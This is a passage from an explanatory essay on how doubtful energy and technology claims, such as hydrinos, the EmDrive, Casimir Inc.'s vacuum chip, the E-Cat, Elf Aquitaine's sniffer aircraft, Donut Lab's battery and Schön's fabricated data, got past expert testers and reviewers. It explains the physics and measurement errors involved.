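In standard physics, hydrogen's lowest energy level is the ground state, at n = 1. Mills claims that n can also be a fraction. At n = ½ the energy would be −54.4 electronvolts, so an atom falling to that level from the ground state would release 40.8 electronvolts, about 28 times as much as it releases when burned. He says that atoms need a catalyst to shrink to these lower levels, which would explain why the hydrogen around us has not already done so.

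Physicists object that squeezing an electron into a smaller space raises its kinetic energy. A standard estimate for an electron held at about a distance r from the nucleus, with a as the usual size of the atom, is

E = 13.6 × [(a/r)² − 2(a/r)] electronvolts

At the usual size this gives −13.6, and at half the size it gives zero, so shrinking the atom takes energy. In 2005 Andreas Rathke of the European Space Agency pointed out that the basic equation of quantum mechanics has solutions for fractional n, but that they cannot describe an electron because the probabilities of finding it in different places do not add up to a finite total.

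The experimental evidence was weaker than Mills's claims, but there was some. In 1996 NASA researchers reported on a cell from the company. They did not reproduce the large gains the company had reported, but they measured heat at 1.06 to 1.68 times the input. They called the evidence far from compelling and suggested that hydrogen and oxygen were recombining in the cell, which can also look like excess heat in cold fusion experiments. In a cell running on ordinary water at 3.7 volts, complete recombination would make the heat appear to be 1.67 times the input.

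Around 2002 Anthony Marchese, a mechanical engineer at Rowan University, won a small NASA grant to study a hydrino rocket. He called himself agnostic about hydrinos but was quite confident that there was no fraud, and he said the only reason to stop would be fear of being bullied. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, had said in 1999 that he was sure the whole thing was a fraud, an accusation that has not been proved. In 2000 lawyers for the company promoting hydrinos wrote to four physicists who had criticised it in the press and called their comments defamatory.

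By 2006 the company had raised more than $60 million. Its investors included two power companies, and its board had included a former head of the US government's nuclear energy programme. It has never delivered a working product, although it expected one within a year in 1999, within months in 2005, and within 12 to 18 months in 2008, after announcing a 50-kilowatt prototype.

In 2014 Mills said that he had not isolated hydrinos and that doing so would be a huge task. If each atom releases 40.8 electronvolts, a 50-kilowatt reactor should produce more than a kilogram of hydrinos a day. Even if the atoms shrank further and released several times as much energy, the reactor would still make plenty for a chemist to collect, and a sample would be far better evidence than a disputed heat measurement.

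### The EmDrive

The British engineer Roger Shawyer proposed the EmDrive around 2001. It is a closed copper cone full of microwaves, and he said it pushed itself towards its narrow end without expelling anything. This would violate the conservation of momentum, the rule that nothing can push itself forward without pushing something else back. Microwaves do press on the cone's walls, but in standard physics these forces cancel out. The EmDrive attracted engineers because it promised spacecraft that needed no propellant and was simple enough for a university laboratory to build.

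In 2016 Harold White and colleagues at Eagleworks, a small NASA laboratory for speculative propulsion, reported in a peer-reviewed journal a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt in vacuum. They used at most about 80 watts, so the force was around a tenth of a millinewton, the weight of 10 milligrams. A beam of light pushes back on its source with 0.0033 millinewtons per kilowatt, so the reported thrust was about 360 times that of a light beam of the same power.

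Such a thruster would also break the conservation of energy. Its thrust adds kinetic energy at a rate equal to force times speed. At 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, that rate would exceed the electrical input once the craft was moving faster than about 830 kilometres a second. A craft propelled by emitting a beam of light avoids this problem because it would have to move faster than light to gain energy at a higher rate than its input.

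Forces this small have many ordinary causes. One is the Earth's magnetic field, which pushes on any wire carrying a current. The force on ten centimetres of unshielded cable carrying 2 amperes can reach a hundredth of a millinewton, a tenth of the reported thrust.

Heat can also imitate thrust. The Eagleworks team hung the thruster on a torsion balance, an arm that swings sideways when something pushes it. If the arm's axis leans slightly, moving a weight on the arm also makes it swing. If a 5-kilogram thruster sits 25 centimetres from an axis leaning by half a degree, a shift of 0.06 millimetres in its centre of mass can imitate the entire reported force. Warming a 30-centimetre copper cavity, fixed at one end, by a little over 20 degrees would shift its centre of mass that far. The team knew that heat moved the balance, so they subtracted a slow thermal drift from the signal and took the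 faster part as thrust. Their result therefore depended on how well they had modelled the drift.

Martin Tajmar's group at the Dresden University of Technology built its own versions of the EmDrive and reported in 2021 that it could reproduce apparent thrusts like NASA's. It traced them to the thruster warming up, which distorted its mounting and moved the balance's zero point. When the group changed the suspension, the apparent thrust disappeared, and any remaining thrust was smaller than the push of a light beam of the same power. This was much stronger evidence against the EmDrive than failing to see the effect, because the group had reproduced the signal and then removed it by removing its cause.

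### The real Casimir effect

White left NASA and founded Casimir Inc., named after the Casimir effect, which is real. The company came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $12 million from investors and a chip that supposedly draws electricity from empty space.

In quantum theory an electromagnetic field is never completely still. Each possible wave of frequency ν has a minimum energy of ½hν, where h is Planck's constant, and this zero-point energy remains even at absolute zero. Two parallel mirrors suppress waves longer than twice the gap between them. The waves outside then press harder than those inside, and the plates move together. Hendrik Casimir predicted this in 1948. For ideal plates a distance d apart, the pressure is

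P = π²ħc / (240 d⁴)

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. At a gap of 100 nanometres it comes to 13 pascals, about one eight-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Physics Today's *Science and technology of the Casimir effect* puts the force between microscopic plates at that distance at a few hundred piconewtons, or trillionths of a newton, and notes that experimenters have seen it many times.

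The plates do work as they close, but only once. University of Illinois Physics Van's *Zero-point Energy?* compares the force to a weak spring, from which nobody can get more energy until someone pulls the plates apart again. The amount is also tiny. Bringing ideal plates from far apart to a gap d releases

energy per unit area = π²ħc / (720 d³)

Closing plates the size of White's chip, 5 millimetres square, to a gap of 100 nanometres releases about 11 trillionths of a joule. That would supply the chip's promised 37.5 microwatts for 0.3 millionths of a second. Closing the gap to 10 nanometres would extend this to 0.3 thousandths of a second.

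Several inventors have tried to repeat the cycle without returning the energy. One proposal is to make a plate less reflective once the plates have closed, so that they can be pulled apart easily, and then restore its reflectivity. Moddel and Dmitriyeva (2009), in *Extraction of Zero-Point Energy from the Vacuum*, reply that if the Casimir force is conservative, resetting the plates takes at least as much energy as their closing releases, whatever route the inventor takes. The inventor also has to count the energy used to weaken and restore the attraction. *Thermodynamic properties of the quantum vacuum* analyzes one such engine theoretically and also finds that the engine cannot extract energy cyclically.

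Other inventors try to turn the fluctuations directly into a current, using a diode instead of plates. A diode is a component that passes current more easily in one direction. Moddel and Dmitriyeva argue that this fails because of detailed balance, the principle that in equilibrium every process runs equally fast forwards and backwards. A warm resistor, for example, sends electrical noise into whatever is connected to it, but a matched resistor at the same temperature sends back just as much. In a diode at equilibrium, electrons likewise cross the junction equally often in each direction. A solar cell can produce a current because sunlight comes from a much hotter body, which pushes the cell far from equilibrium. Vacuum fluctuations cannot do this because they are already in equilibrium with the device. Moddel and Dmitriyeva add that if diodes could draw a current from the fluctuations, many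 natural materials would do the same and stay permanently warm.

### Casimir Inc.'s chip

White agrees that ordinary Casimir plates work only once, like a battery. In The Debrief's *Free Energy from the Vacuum?* he says that his MicroSparc chip avoids this problem because it has no moving parts. Each microscopic cavity has fixed walls and, between them, a row of tiny pillars insulated from the walls. He says that fluctuations outside the cavity stir up electrons in the walls, and that occasionally one tunnels across to a pillar. The vacuum is quieter inside the cavity, so he expects the electron to be far less likely to tunnel back. He says this produces a one-way flow, and that millions of cavities would add up to a continuous current.

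The company reports experimental results as well as a theory. White says that his team has made hundreds of prototypes at university facilities, including those of MIT and Texas A&M. The team tested chips for several weeks in dark enclosures that block radio waves and found signals well above the noise of their instruments. DARPA, the US military research agency, paid for early work on the cavities. White says that the underlying physics is not new and that the remaining obstacles are in engineering and manufacturing.

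The strongest objection concerns the one-way flow. MForum.ru's *«Вечный двигатель» или научный прорыв?* (2026), a Russian trade report, cites unnamed specialists who say that the symmetry of tunnelling rules it out for a simple barrier. Detailed balance leads to the same conclusion. If electrons at first crossed to the pillars more often than they returned, the pillars would become negatively charged and repel further electrons until the two rates matched. That could leave a steady voltage but not a steady current. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder called the chip a perpetual motion machine in a video title, according to Mindplex's *Does Casimir's MicroSparc chip extract zero point energy from the quantum vacuum?* (2026), whose writer hopes that White is right.

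If the critics are correct, the voltage has an ordinary source, and there are several candidates. Two different metals in contact develop a voltage between their surfaces, often tenths of a volt. This voltage cannot drive a steady current around a circuit that is all at one temperature. White's team also mapped electric fields in the cavities by Kelvin probe microscopy, which measures this kind of surface voltage. Insulating layers can hold trapped charge for a long time, and sensitive meters leak small currents. Dark, shielded boxes keep out light and radio waves but don't remove any of these possible sources.

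A steady current of one picoamp, a trillionth of an ampere, doesn't rule out a chemical source even if it lasts for weeks. Over three weeks it adds up to less than two millionths of a coulomb, which corrosion could supply by dissolving 0.2 billionths of a gram of aluminium in a trace of moisture.

The gap between the prototypes and the product is enormous:

| | Voltage | Current | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
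| Promised chip | 1.5 volts | 25 microamps | 37.5 microwatts |
| Prototypes, as White describes them | millivolts to volts | picoamps | at 1 volt and 1 picoamp, 0.000001 microwatts |

The company must increase the power about 37 million times, based on the figures in the bottom row. The factor would still be 375,000 at 100 picoamps and 1 volt, and it would be in the billions if the voltage were only a few thousandths of a volt. These comparisons may understate the increase needed, because a weak source usually gives its highest voltage when no current flows. 4orbs' *Two Vacuum Chips*, on an enthusiasts' website, mentions a reading of about 30 millivolts, a fiftieth of the promised voltage, shown on a podcast in May 2025.

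Some reports have blurred the difference between the chip's intended output and its actual output. In its announcement, published by The Quantum Insider as *Casimir Launches With $12 Million Oversubscribed Seed Round*, the company said the chip "is designed to produce" 1.5 volts at 25 microamps. But MForum.ru reported that, according to the developer, the device could already deliver up to 20 microamps at 1.5 volts.

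The announcement also said that White's 2026 paper in *Physical Review Research* explained why the cavities produce usable electricity. According to Mindplex, the paper models the vacuum as a springy medium and derives the energy levels of hydrogen from it, but does not describe a device that harvests energy. An investor can therefore learn little about the chip from the fact that the paper passed peer review.

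In August 2026 the company announced an award from SpaceWERX, a US Air Force innovation unit, to study whether the technology is feasible. Such awards typically range from $75,000 to $180,000, according to The Debrief's *Air Force Research Lab's Innovation Unit SpaceWERX Funds Controversial Vacuum Energy Company*. The article also says nobody has independently demonstrated continuous usable power from the chip. The company still plans to sell it by 2028.

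The finished product would be much easier to test than the prototypes. If the chip is half a millimetre thick, a good lithium battery of the same size could deliver 37.5 microwatts for only about ten days. A chip that delivered that much power for a year in a sealed box at an even temperature would need some other explanation.

### The attraction of a small unexplained signal

Only some of these machines produced a signal that outsiders could measure. Steorn's jury never saw a gain, and the engineers who tested Newman's motor found a clear loss. But NASA's hydrino cell, the EmDrive and White's prototypes each gave a small reading that was hard to explain at first. One of Prebys's warning signs is a faint signal that never grows with further work. The EmDrive's apparent thrust disappeared altogether when Tajmar's group improved the balance.

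A reading that seems to break the laws of physics is a good problem for an engineer, because it has a definite cause and finding it takes skills that engineers are proud of. Many engineers also find it unsatisfying to reject a measurement on principle without knowing what went wrong. The inventors start from real physical effects, such as magnetic delay, radiation pressure or the Casimir force. An engineer can confirm these effects in a textbook and may then treat the rest of the claim as a matter of design.

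Engineers sometimes keep testing these machines even when they know the objections. Moddel and Dmitriyeva ruled out two kinds of vacuum machine and then built a third, which pumped gas through tiny Casimir cavities, because they could find no law that plainly forbade it. They called their first results tantalizing but inconclusive, since the power was lower than they had expected. According to peterbb's physics forum post *In light of new evidence, what might be behind the Casimir Effect?*, Moddel has since published a report of a steady current from a device that combines a Casimir cavity with a very thin insulating layer.

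Past failures discourage testers less than one might expect. Harold Puthoff, a physicist who hopes to tap zero-point energy, ran an institute that examined about ten energy devices in ten years and found none that worked, according to Yam (1997). Taken alone, ten failures out of ten are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as one in four. The eleventh device is so unlikely to work because of the much larger body of evidence for the conservation laws. An engineer who sets that evidence aside to give an inventor a fair hearing has very little evidence left against the claim.

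## How did closed devices pass tests run by experts?

The engineers who tested Joseph Newman's motor had it for more than two months and connected their own resistors to it. Other claimants have given experts much less freedom. The experts may receive a sealed device, run it on a power unit that came with it, or measure only the properties on the client's list. Their measurements and report can then be accurate but leave the main claim untested.

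A test report describes what one sample did, with certain inputs, on certain instruments. The claim usually goes further, for example to where a device's heat comes from or what a product contains. An inventor who keeps the case shut can hide an energy source inside, and one who supplies the input can supply more than the testers know about. A company that chooses the measurements can pick ones that an ordinary product would also do well on. It can also have one version tested and sell another. Keeping the case shut doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company with a real trade secret also has reason to do so.

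### Andrea Rossi and the E-Cat

Rossi, the inventor of the E-Cat, had a philosophy degree from Milan and a chemical engineering degree from a Californian institution that later closed as a diploma mill. In 1978 he founded Petroldragon, a company that was paid to process toxic waste and claimed to turn it into oil. Investigators found that none of the oil had reached the market and that the company was storing the waste or dumping it illegally. Rossi was arrested and tried on 56 counts, and was convicted on five related to tax fraud. An Italian newspaper reported in 2004 that he had been acquitted in the toxic waste case.

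He then worked in the United States on thermoelectric generators, which turn a temperature difference into electricity. He suggested that his could reach 20 percent efficiency, when a few percent is normal, and sent 27 of them to a US Army research centre. Nineteen produced no electricity, and the other eight produced less than one watt each instead of the expected 800 to 1,000. The Army could find this out without knowing how the devices worked, because it had them and only had to measure their output.

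Rossi's record was a good reason to test the E-Cat without relying on him, though it doesn't show that the device failed. He also had a respected supporter in Sergio Focardi, an emeritus professor of physics at Bologna and former dean of its science faculty. Focardi had been studying heat from nickel and hydrogen since the early 1990s, and he worked with Rossi from 2007 until his own death in June 2013. In January 2011 the two men said they had demonstrated a commercially viable nuclear heat source. Focardi's career made the claim look more credible, but the device still had to be tested.

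Rossi's international patent application received an unfavourable preliminary report on the grounds that a claim so far outside accepted physics needed either experimental evidence or a firm theoretical basis. In 2012 the Australian businessman Dick Smith offered him $1 million to prove that the device's output was many times its input, but Rossi declined.

### The 2013 test

The next evidence came from academics. *Indication of anomalous heat energy production in a reactor device* (Levi, Foschi and colleagues, 2013) described two experiments on a version called the E-Cat HT. Four of the seven authors were at Uppsala University, one was at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and Giuseppe Levi was at Bologna, Focardi's university. The device was a tube heated by electric coils and containing a little hydrogen-loaded nickel powder and some additives. The group measured the heat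 with thermal cameras that recorded the tube every second. In both experiments, they reported more heat than the electricity could have produced.

They also ran a control in the 116-hour experiment, using the tube without its powder, and found no extra heat. If their method had always overestimated heat, the empty tube should have seemed to produce extra heat too, provided they ran it at a similar temperature. This was better evidence than most inventors of energy machines have offered.

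But an empty run can't reveal an error that occurs only when the device is active. Suppose the power unit sends direct current only during the active run. A common type of clamp meter, which closes around a wire and works like a transformer, detects alternating current but not direct current, so the direct current would heat the tube without appearing in the reading. Nobody has established that this happened with the E-Cat. Testers can rule this out by using their own power supply or by measuring every wire with an instrument that detects both kinds of current.

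The group's most striking result was an energy density far above that of any chemical fuel. Even on their most conservative assumptions about error, they put it ten times higher than that of conventional sources. This result depends on the same heat measurement, so it isn't separate evidence for a nuclear reaction. If the testers overestimated the heat by 500 watts throughout a 116-hour run, the error would total 58 kilowatt-hours, or 209 megajoules. For one gram of powder, that is more than a thousand times the energy from burning a gram of hydrogen. A longer run would make the figure larger. Taking a picture every second wouldn't reduce this error, because a wrong setting affects all 417,600 pictures in the same way.

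Two nuclear physicists at Uppsala, Ericsson and Pomp (2013), soon replied to their colleagues in *Comments on the report "Indications of anomalous heat energy production"*. They said that the people and circumstances involved made the test far from independent, and they found that the facts in the report often did not support its claims. The claims would need new physics in several areas, including a nuclear process that gave off no radiation and materials with extreme new properties. Ericsson and Pomp thought a measurement problem was much more likely.

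### How a thermal camera can multiply heat

In 2014 most of the same group tested a later E-Cat in Lugano, Switzerland. The reactor was a tube of alumina, a white ceramic. They used thermal cameras again, and again reported far more heat than the electricity supplied. Critics who reworked the result argued that the group had set the cameras to the wrong emissivity.

Emissivity is how much radiation a surface gives off compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. A thermal camera calculates temperature from the infrared radiation it measures in a limited band of wavelengths. It divides that measurement by the emissivity the user has entered, then works out how hot an ideal radiator would have to be to give off that much.

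For a camera that works near a wavelength of 10 micrometres, the signal is proportional to

emissivity / (e^(1439/T) − 1)

where T is the absolute temperature of the surface. The figures that follow are round numbers that show how the error works, not the group's readings. Suppose that the tube is really at 800°C, or 1,073 kelvin. An ideal surface would give a signal of 0.354 on this scale. Alumina radiates very well near 10 micrometres, with an emissivity of perhaps 0.95, so the camera receives 0.337.

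Now suppose the user has entered an emissivity of 0.45. The camera divides 0.337 by 0.45 to get 0.748, the value for an ideal surface. Solving the formula for T gives about 1,695 kelvin, or 1,420°C, which is more than 600 degrees too high even though the camera is working correctly.

A careful person could easily enter 0.45, because it is a reasonable emissivity for very hot alumina, averaged over all wavelengths. At such temperatures a surface gives off most of its energy at wavelengths of a few micrometres or less, where alumina is a poor radiator. The testers need this average to calculate the total heat, but for the camera setting they need the emissivity in the camera's own band.

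The next step is to turn the temperature into heat. The power a surface radiates is

P = emissivity × σ × A × T⁴

where A is its area and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity here is the average over all wavelengths. A tube 20 centimetres long and 2 centimetres thick has an area of about 0.0126 square metres. At its true temperature, with an average emissivity of 0.6, it radiates about 570 watts. At the false temperature, with the value of 0.45, the formula gives about 2,650 watts. If 570 watts of electricity are keeping the tube hot, and the air carries away a negligible amount, the testers will calculate a COP of about 4.7 for an ordinary electric heater.

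Most of the overstatement arises because radiated power rises with the fourth power of the temperature in kelvin. That temperature is 58 percent too high, and 1.58⁴ is about 6.2. The lower average emissivity reduces the overstatement to a factor of 4.7.

The camera's wavelength also increased the error. At 10 micrometres, the radiation from a very hot surface rises only slightly faster than its temperature, so the camera converts a signal that seems twice as strong into a much higher temperature. An instrument that measured radiation at all wavelengths would have overstated the temperature by only about 20 percent with the same wrong number.

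An empty tube run at the same electrical power would reveal the mistake, because it would also seem to produce 2,650 watts. A much cooler empty tube would be a poor check, because alumina's average emissivity is higher at lower temperatures and so closer to the correct camera setting. A better test would be to surround the reactor with flowing water and measure how much the water warmed, which requires no camera.

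This kind of error can happen without any trick by the inventor. Testers who are allowed to examine a reactor only from the outside depend heavily on one indirect measurement, and people trained in nuclear physics don't necessarily know how a ceramic radiates heat.

### The investor's own attempts

The American company Industrial Heat acquired rights to the E-Cat in 2014. Rossi later said the company had not paid his licence fees, and Industrial Heat said it could not reproduce his results. They settled their dispute in 2017 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the device worked, and there was no finding of fraud.

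Industrial Heat's failure to reproduce the effect is some evidence against the E-Cat, because the company had bought the rights and stood to gain a great deal if the device worked. By the time of the lawsuit, however, the company also had a financial reason to say that it didn't. Other independent attempts to reproduce the effect also failed.

### Elf Aquitaine's sniffer aircraft

In the 1970s the French oil company Elf Aquitaine bought an invention whose promoters controlled almost everything about its demonstrations. Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian electrician, and Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count, had first offered it as a machine that would find underground water from the air, but it failed tests in Spain. After oil prices quadrupled in 1973, de Villegas said it could also find oil. An Italian industrialist paid for surveys in South Africa, where drillers went down 6,000 metres and found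 no oil.

Elf's managers apparently knew nothing of these failures. In the spring of 1976 Bonassoli agreed to demonstrate his machines to them on condition that no scientists attended, because they might steal his ideas. He installed the equipment behind curtains in an aircraft and flew it over known oil fields. The machines flashed, drew lines on a screen and printed maps that looked almost identical to published exploration reports.

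The match persuaded the Elf observers, among them the company's founder, Pierre Guillaumat, a mining engineer by training. It was not good evidence, because Bonassoli could have known what lay below. The fields were already mapped, and during later tests Elf's own staff gave him earlier surveys of the areas he was about to fly over, so a machine that only copied the surveys would have passed every such test.

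That May, Elf signed a contract for 200 million Swiss francs, about $80 million at the time, with a second for 250 million to follow. Drilling was the one test Bonassoli could not prepare for, and every well was dry. He said the device was too accurate and needed more development. The project was secret, apparently even from Elf's civilian directors, and this secrecy excluded the people most likely to object.

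Elf's next head, Albin Chalandon, at first supported the project but found no usable result in its records. In May 1979 he brought in Jules Horowitz, the head of research at the French atomic energy agency. Horowitz asked Bonassoli which everyday objects the machine could detect through a wall, and did not ask to open it. After two failures, Bonassoli agreed that it could easily detect a metal ruler. Horowitz took the ruler behind the wall and bent it into an L while out of sight, but the machine printed a short straight line.

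Horowitz's test worked for the same reason as Wood's removal of the N-ray prism in the dark. The claimant had agreed beforehand that the machine could do the task, and only the examiner knew the right answer. A real detector would have drawn an L, but someone preparing the output in advance would expect the ruler to be straight and draw it that way. Horowitz didn't need to know how the machine supposedly worked or look inside it.

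A month later another demonstration showed that the images on the screen came from inside the machine. One cabinet contained a photocopier, which Bonassoli had used to reproduce his hand-drawn copies of Elf's surveys and present them as results. He said the whole secret lay in one component, which he kept in a locked box and refused to show. Elf had spent more than $150 million. In 1984, when journalists asked Bonassoli about fraud, he replied that the machine had greatly improved since the 1970s.

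### What VTT measured for Donut Lab

Donut Lab, an Estonian-registered battery company with Finnish founders, gave its cells to a respected laboratory but chose what the laboratory would measure. Donut Lab announced a solid-state battery for electric vehicles at the CES electronics show in January 2026. Ordinary lithium-ion batteries have a liquid electrolyte, through which charged atoms travel between the electrodes. A solid electrolyte could in theory let a battery store more energy and charge faster, but manufacturers have struggled to mass-produce solid-state cells.

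Donut Lab promised a battery that would store 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) and last up to 100,000 charging cycles. Its chief executive, Marko Lehtimäki, said the company could already make a gigawatt-hour of batteries a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Donut Lab and its partner Verge Motorcycles had offered no evidence. The companies said the proof would come when customers received their $30,000 motorcycles, due by the end of March.

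In February the company published the first results from VTT, Finland's technical research centre. It had commissioned VTT to measure how fast the cell charged and how hot it got, according to TimesLIVE's *Finnish tech startup’s solid-state EV battery cell charges in seven minutes* (2026). The cell, with a nominal capacity of 26 ampere-hours, charged fully in just over 12 minutes at one rate and just over seven at a faster one. After the fastest charges it discharged at least 98.4 percent of its capacity. This was a real result, since many electric vehicle cells charge much more slowly.

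Further reports covered heat, cold and how well the cell held its charge. According to Geeky Gadgets' *Further Donut Lab Solid-State Battery Test Shows 110% Capacity at 80C*, VTT followed a test plan from Donut Lab in the high-temperature test. A laboratory can weigh a cell in seconds, but none of the early reports gave the cell's weight or size, as Electrek pointed out. Readers therefore couldn't use them to check the cell's energy density, the company's best-known number.

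The reports did not establish the type of battery either. *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 5C Cycling Test of a Damaged Cell* (Hentunen, March 2026) described the samples as devices "which the customer identified as solid-state battery cells", meaning that VTT had not checked. Electronic Design's *VTT Report on Donut Lab’s Solid-State Battery is a Nothingburger* argued that nothing in the first results distinguished the cell from an ordinary lithium-ion cell with a nickel-manganese-cobalt cathode.

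| What Donut Lab claimed | What the laboratories tested in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Very fast charging | VTT confirmed it on a V1 cell |
| 400 Wh/kg | The early reports gave no weight; VTT measured 409.3 Wh/kg in September on a V1.5 cell |
| Up to 100,000 cycles | VTT cycled a damaged cell, which says little about healthy ones |
| Solid-state construction | VTT made no finding; Intertek confirmed a stacked structure but did not examine the electrolyte |
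| Neither lithium-ion nor sodium | Intertek measured two elements in a sample from a "next generation" cell |

No laboratory could have confirmed the cycle life directly in that time. Even with a full charge and discharge every 24 minutes, 100,000 cycles would take more than four and a half years.

### The evidence for an ordinary lithium-ion cell

VTT's measurements still contained clues to the cell's chemistry. The YouTube creator Ziroth examined them with help from more than 20 battery experts and concluded that it was an ordinary lithium-ion cell (Jacobs, *Experts say Donut Lab's "breakthrough" solid-state battery is just ordinary lithium-ion*).

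The cell's voltage was one clue to its chemistry, because each pair of electrode materials has a typical voltage at a given state of charge. The cell VTT tested showed 3.7 to 3.8 volts when half charged, which is normal for lithium-ion cells with nickel-rich cathodes. Sodium-ion cells, which many people suspected Donut Lab of using, usually have a lower voltage.

The other clue was how the cell swelled as it charged. In most lithium-ion cells, the negative electrode is graphite, which is made of stacked sheets of carbon. Lithium enters the gaps between the sheets and pushes them apart. Around the middle of the charge, the lithium rearranges itself among the gaps, and the graphite expands at a different rate for a while. This puts a small kink in the expansion curve at 50 to 60 percent charge, according to InsideEVs, and the Donut Lab cell had the same kink. Sodium does not enter graphite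 in this way, so the kink is stronger evidence of a lithium-ion cell than the voltage is.

Ziroth also estimated the energy density, using a capacity of 94 watt-hours from VTT's results and a mass of 315 grams that Donut Lab had given at CES:

94 Wh / 0.315 kg ≈ 298 Wh/kg

The estimated energy density of about 300 Wh/kg is good for a lithium-ion cell but a quarter below the company's claim of 400 Wh/kg. To match the claim, the cell would have had to weigh 235 grams. The estimate assumes that the cell VTT tested weighed the same as the one at CES, which the early reports did not confirm.

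The voltage and swelling are evidence about the electrodes, but they can't show whether the electrolyte between them was liquid or solid, so the cell could still be lithium-ion with a solid electrolyte. The investigation traced the technology to a German company, CT Coatings, whose own cell had nearly the same energy density.

In its *Statement regarding recent discussions on Donut Battery*, Donut Lab replied that Ziroth had only compiled claims it had already answered. The reply stood by the company's technical data but did not explain the kink. Donut Lab also said that Ziroth had a commercial partnership with CATL, a Chinese competitor. Such a partnership is a reason to check his work, which anyone can do by repeating the calculation from the published figures.

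Lauri Peltola, until recently the commercial director of Donut Lab's partner Nordic Nano, also filed a criminal complaint alleging misleading communication and unfounded promises. According to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' article *HS*, which summarises a report in Helsingin Sanomat, he believed the battery fell short of its promised performance and the company had given a false picture of its readiness for mass production. Donut Lab replied that Peltola had not been on the team developing the battery and lacked current information, and that Nordic Nano had reported him to the police. No fraud has been established, and it is unclear whether the police have opened an investigation into either complaint.

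### New tests on different cells

In September VTT finally weighed a cell. Hentunen (2026) reported 409.3 Wh/kg for the V1.5 cell at 25°C, with a discharge lasting about ten hours. This direct measurement is much better evidence about that cell than an estimate from a trade-show weight. It doesn't refute the estimate of 298 Wh/kg, which was for an earlier version. In *Independent test confirms energy density of Donut Battery*, the company said the new cell had the same chemistry as those in VTT's earlier tests but was "only energy optimised".

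Optimising a cell for energy usually makes it charge more slowly. Thicker electrodes store more energy for a given weight, but charge takes longer to pass through them. The fast charging and the 409 Wh/kg therefore come from two different versions, and neither test shows that one cell can do both. Some specialised lithium cells also exceed 400 Wh/kg, so the chemistry can't be identified from that figure. As Electrek noted, VTT made no finding on the chemistry, and "solid-state" appeared in the report only as part of the customer's project name.

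Three weeks later Donut Lab published a chemical test by the company Intertek and said in *Intertekin tekemä alkuainetesti osoittaa* (2026) that the result proved its battery was neither lithium-ion nor sodium. Intertek had dissolved about half a gram of electrode material in nitric acid and found 3.4 parts per million of lithium and 632 of sodium.

A lithium-ion cell could not run on so little lithium. Delivering the 26.5 ampere-hours that VTT measured in an early cell requires about 6.9 grams of lithium to move from one electrode to the other. In a 315-gram cell, that is around 22,000 parts per million, more than 6,000 times what Intertek found. If the sample was representative, it did not come from an ordinary lithium-ion cell.

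But Donut Lab had taken the cell apart before delivering the sample, according to Evertiq's *Donut Labs batteri testat av Intertek* (2026). Intertek measured only two elements, and nothing in its report connects the sample to the V1.5 cell that VTT weighed. Donut Lab describes the dismantled cell as its next generation. If Ziroth's experts read the kink correctly, the early cells contained lithium and graphite, and Intertek analysed something with a different chemistry. Someone could settle this by cutting open the cell that VTT weighed and charged, and analysing all its elements.

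Intertek also found that Donut Lab's cells were bipolar, meaning that each contains several smaller cells stacked and connected in series. Lehtimäki regards this as indirect proof of a solid electrolyte. ETN's *Donut Lab lupaa ihmeakkunsa autoon vuoden sisällä* points out that bipolar cells can also have a liquid electrolyte, although this makes it harder to keep the smaller cells apart. The finding slightly weakens the voltage argument. If VTT's early cell was bipolar too, its 3.7 volts could have come from two smaller cells of 1.85 volts each, with some other chemistry, though the kink would still need an explanation.

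*Donut Battery cold-weather test points to resilient performance at -30°C* (Sandle, 2026) reports the latest result, that the battery kept 97 percent of its capacity at −30°C in a VTT test. An ordinary lithium-ion cell usually loses much more in such cold. Donut Lab missed its end-of-March deadline for putting the battery in a production vehicle, and Lehtimäki now promises to demonstrate it in cars on a track within a year. Electrek noted that if production motorcycles reach customers, anyone with a scale and enough time will be able to test the energy density and cycle life of a cell that the company did not select.

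## How did invented research data get past expert reviewers?

Invented data can get past referees, the specialists whom a journal asks to judge a manuscript, because they usually see only a description of the experiment and graphs of the results. They rarely see the original recordings and almost never visit the laboratory. In the three cases below, the people misled included leading members of the claimant's own profession. Official inquiries found misconduct in two of the cases, and in the third a university said it had no confidence in the data.

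### Jan Hendrik Schön's graphs

Schön was a young physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies. Within a few years he reported transistors made from single layers of molecules and a plastic that became a superconductor, meaning it carried electricity without resistance. Durrani (2002) writes in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* that physicists first suspected him in 2002, when they noticed similar graphs in two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The graphs supposedly came from different experiments, but they had the same noise, the small random variations that heat and electronics add to any measurement.

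Similar devices should give curves of similar shape, so a matching shape is no reason for suspicion, but noise differs from one measurement to the next. Suppose a curve has 40 points, and the noise at each point is equally likely to take any of ten distinguishable values. The chance that a second measurement has the same noise at every point is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Two curves with identical noise must therefore have come from one set of numbers, although this can happen innocently if a scientist attaches the wrong file.

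Bell Labs appointed a committee that May under Malcolm Beasley, a physicist at Stanford. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). It found six others troubling but did not consider the evidence compelling. The committee could compare curves point by point because it had electronic drafts that still contained the numbers behind the figures.

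Schön said he could have substituted whole data sets by honest mistake. That explanation is harder to believe for the single curves, and pieces of curves, that he reused to represent different materials. He also plotted mathematical functions in place of measurements. In one figure on the superconducting plastic, identical curves appeared several times, in whole or in part, and the committee thought they could not possibly be real data. The journal's referees saw that figure, but their job was to judge whether the curves made physical sense, and they would have had to look for copied noise to catch the problem.

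Some of the allegations concerned data that were too precise. Suppose an instrument has a typical error of 5 percent, but 20 consecutive readings fall within half a percent of a smooth theoretical curve. With ordinary random errors, that would happen about once in 10²² attempts. A referee checking whether the theory fits may take such a graph as excellent support.

Schön made the devices, measured them and processed the data almost entirely alone, using starting materials that others supplied. No colleague witnessed any of the most important results. The papers had 20 co-authors in all, however, which could give readers the impression that many people had seen the experiments. Beasley and colleagues cleared every co-author of misconduct, but found no accepted standard for how much a co-author should check. They thought the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities and left questions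 about one of them open.

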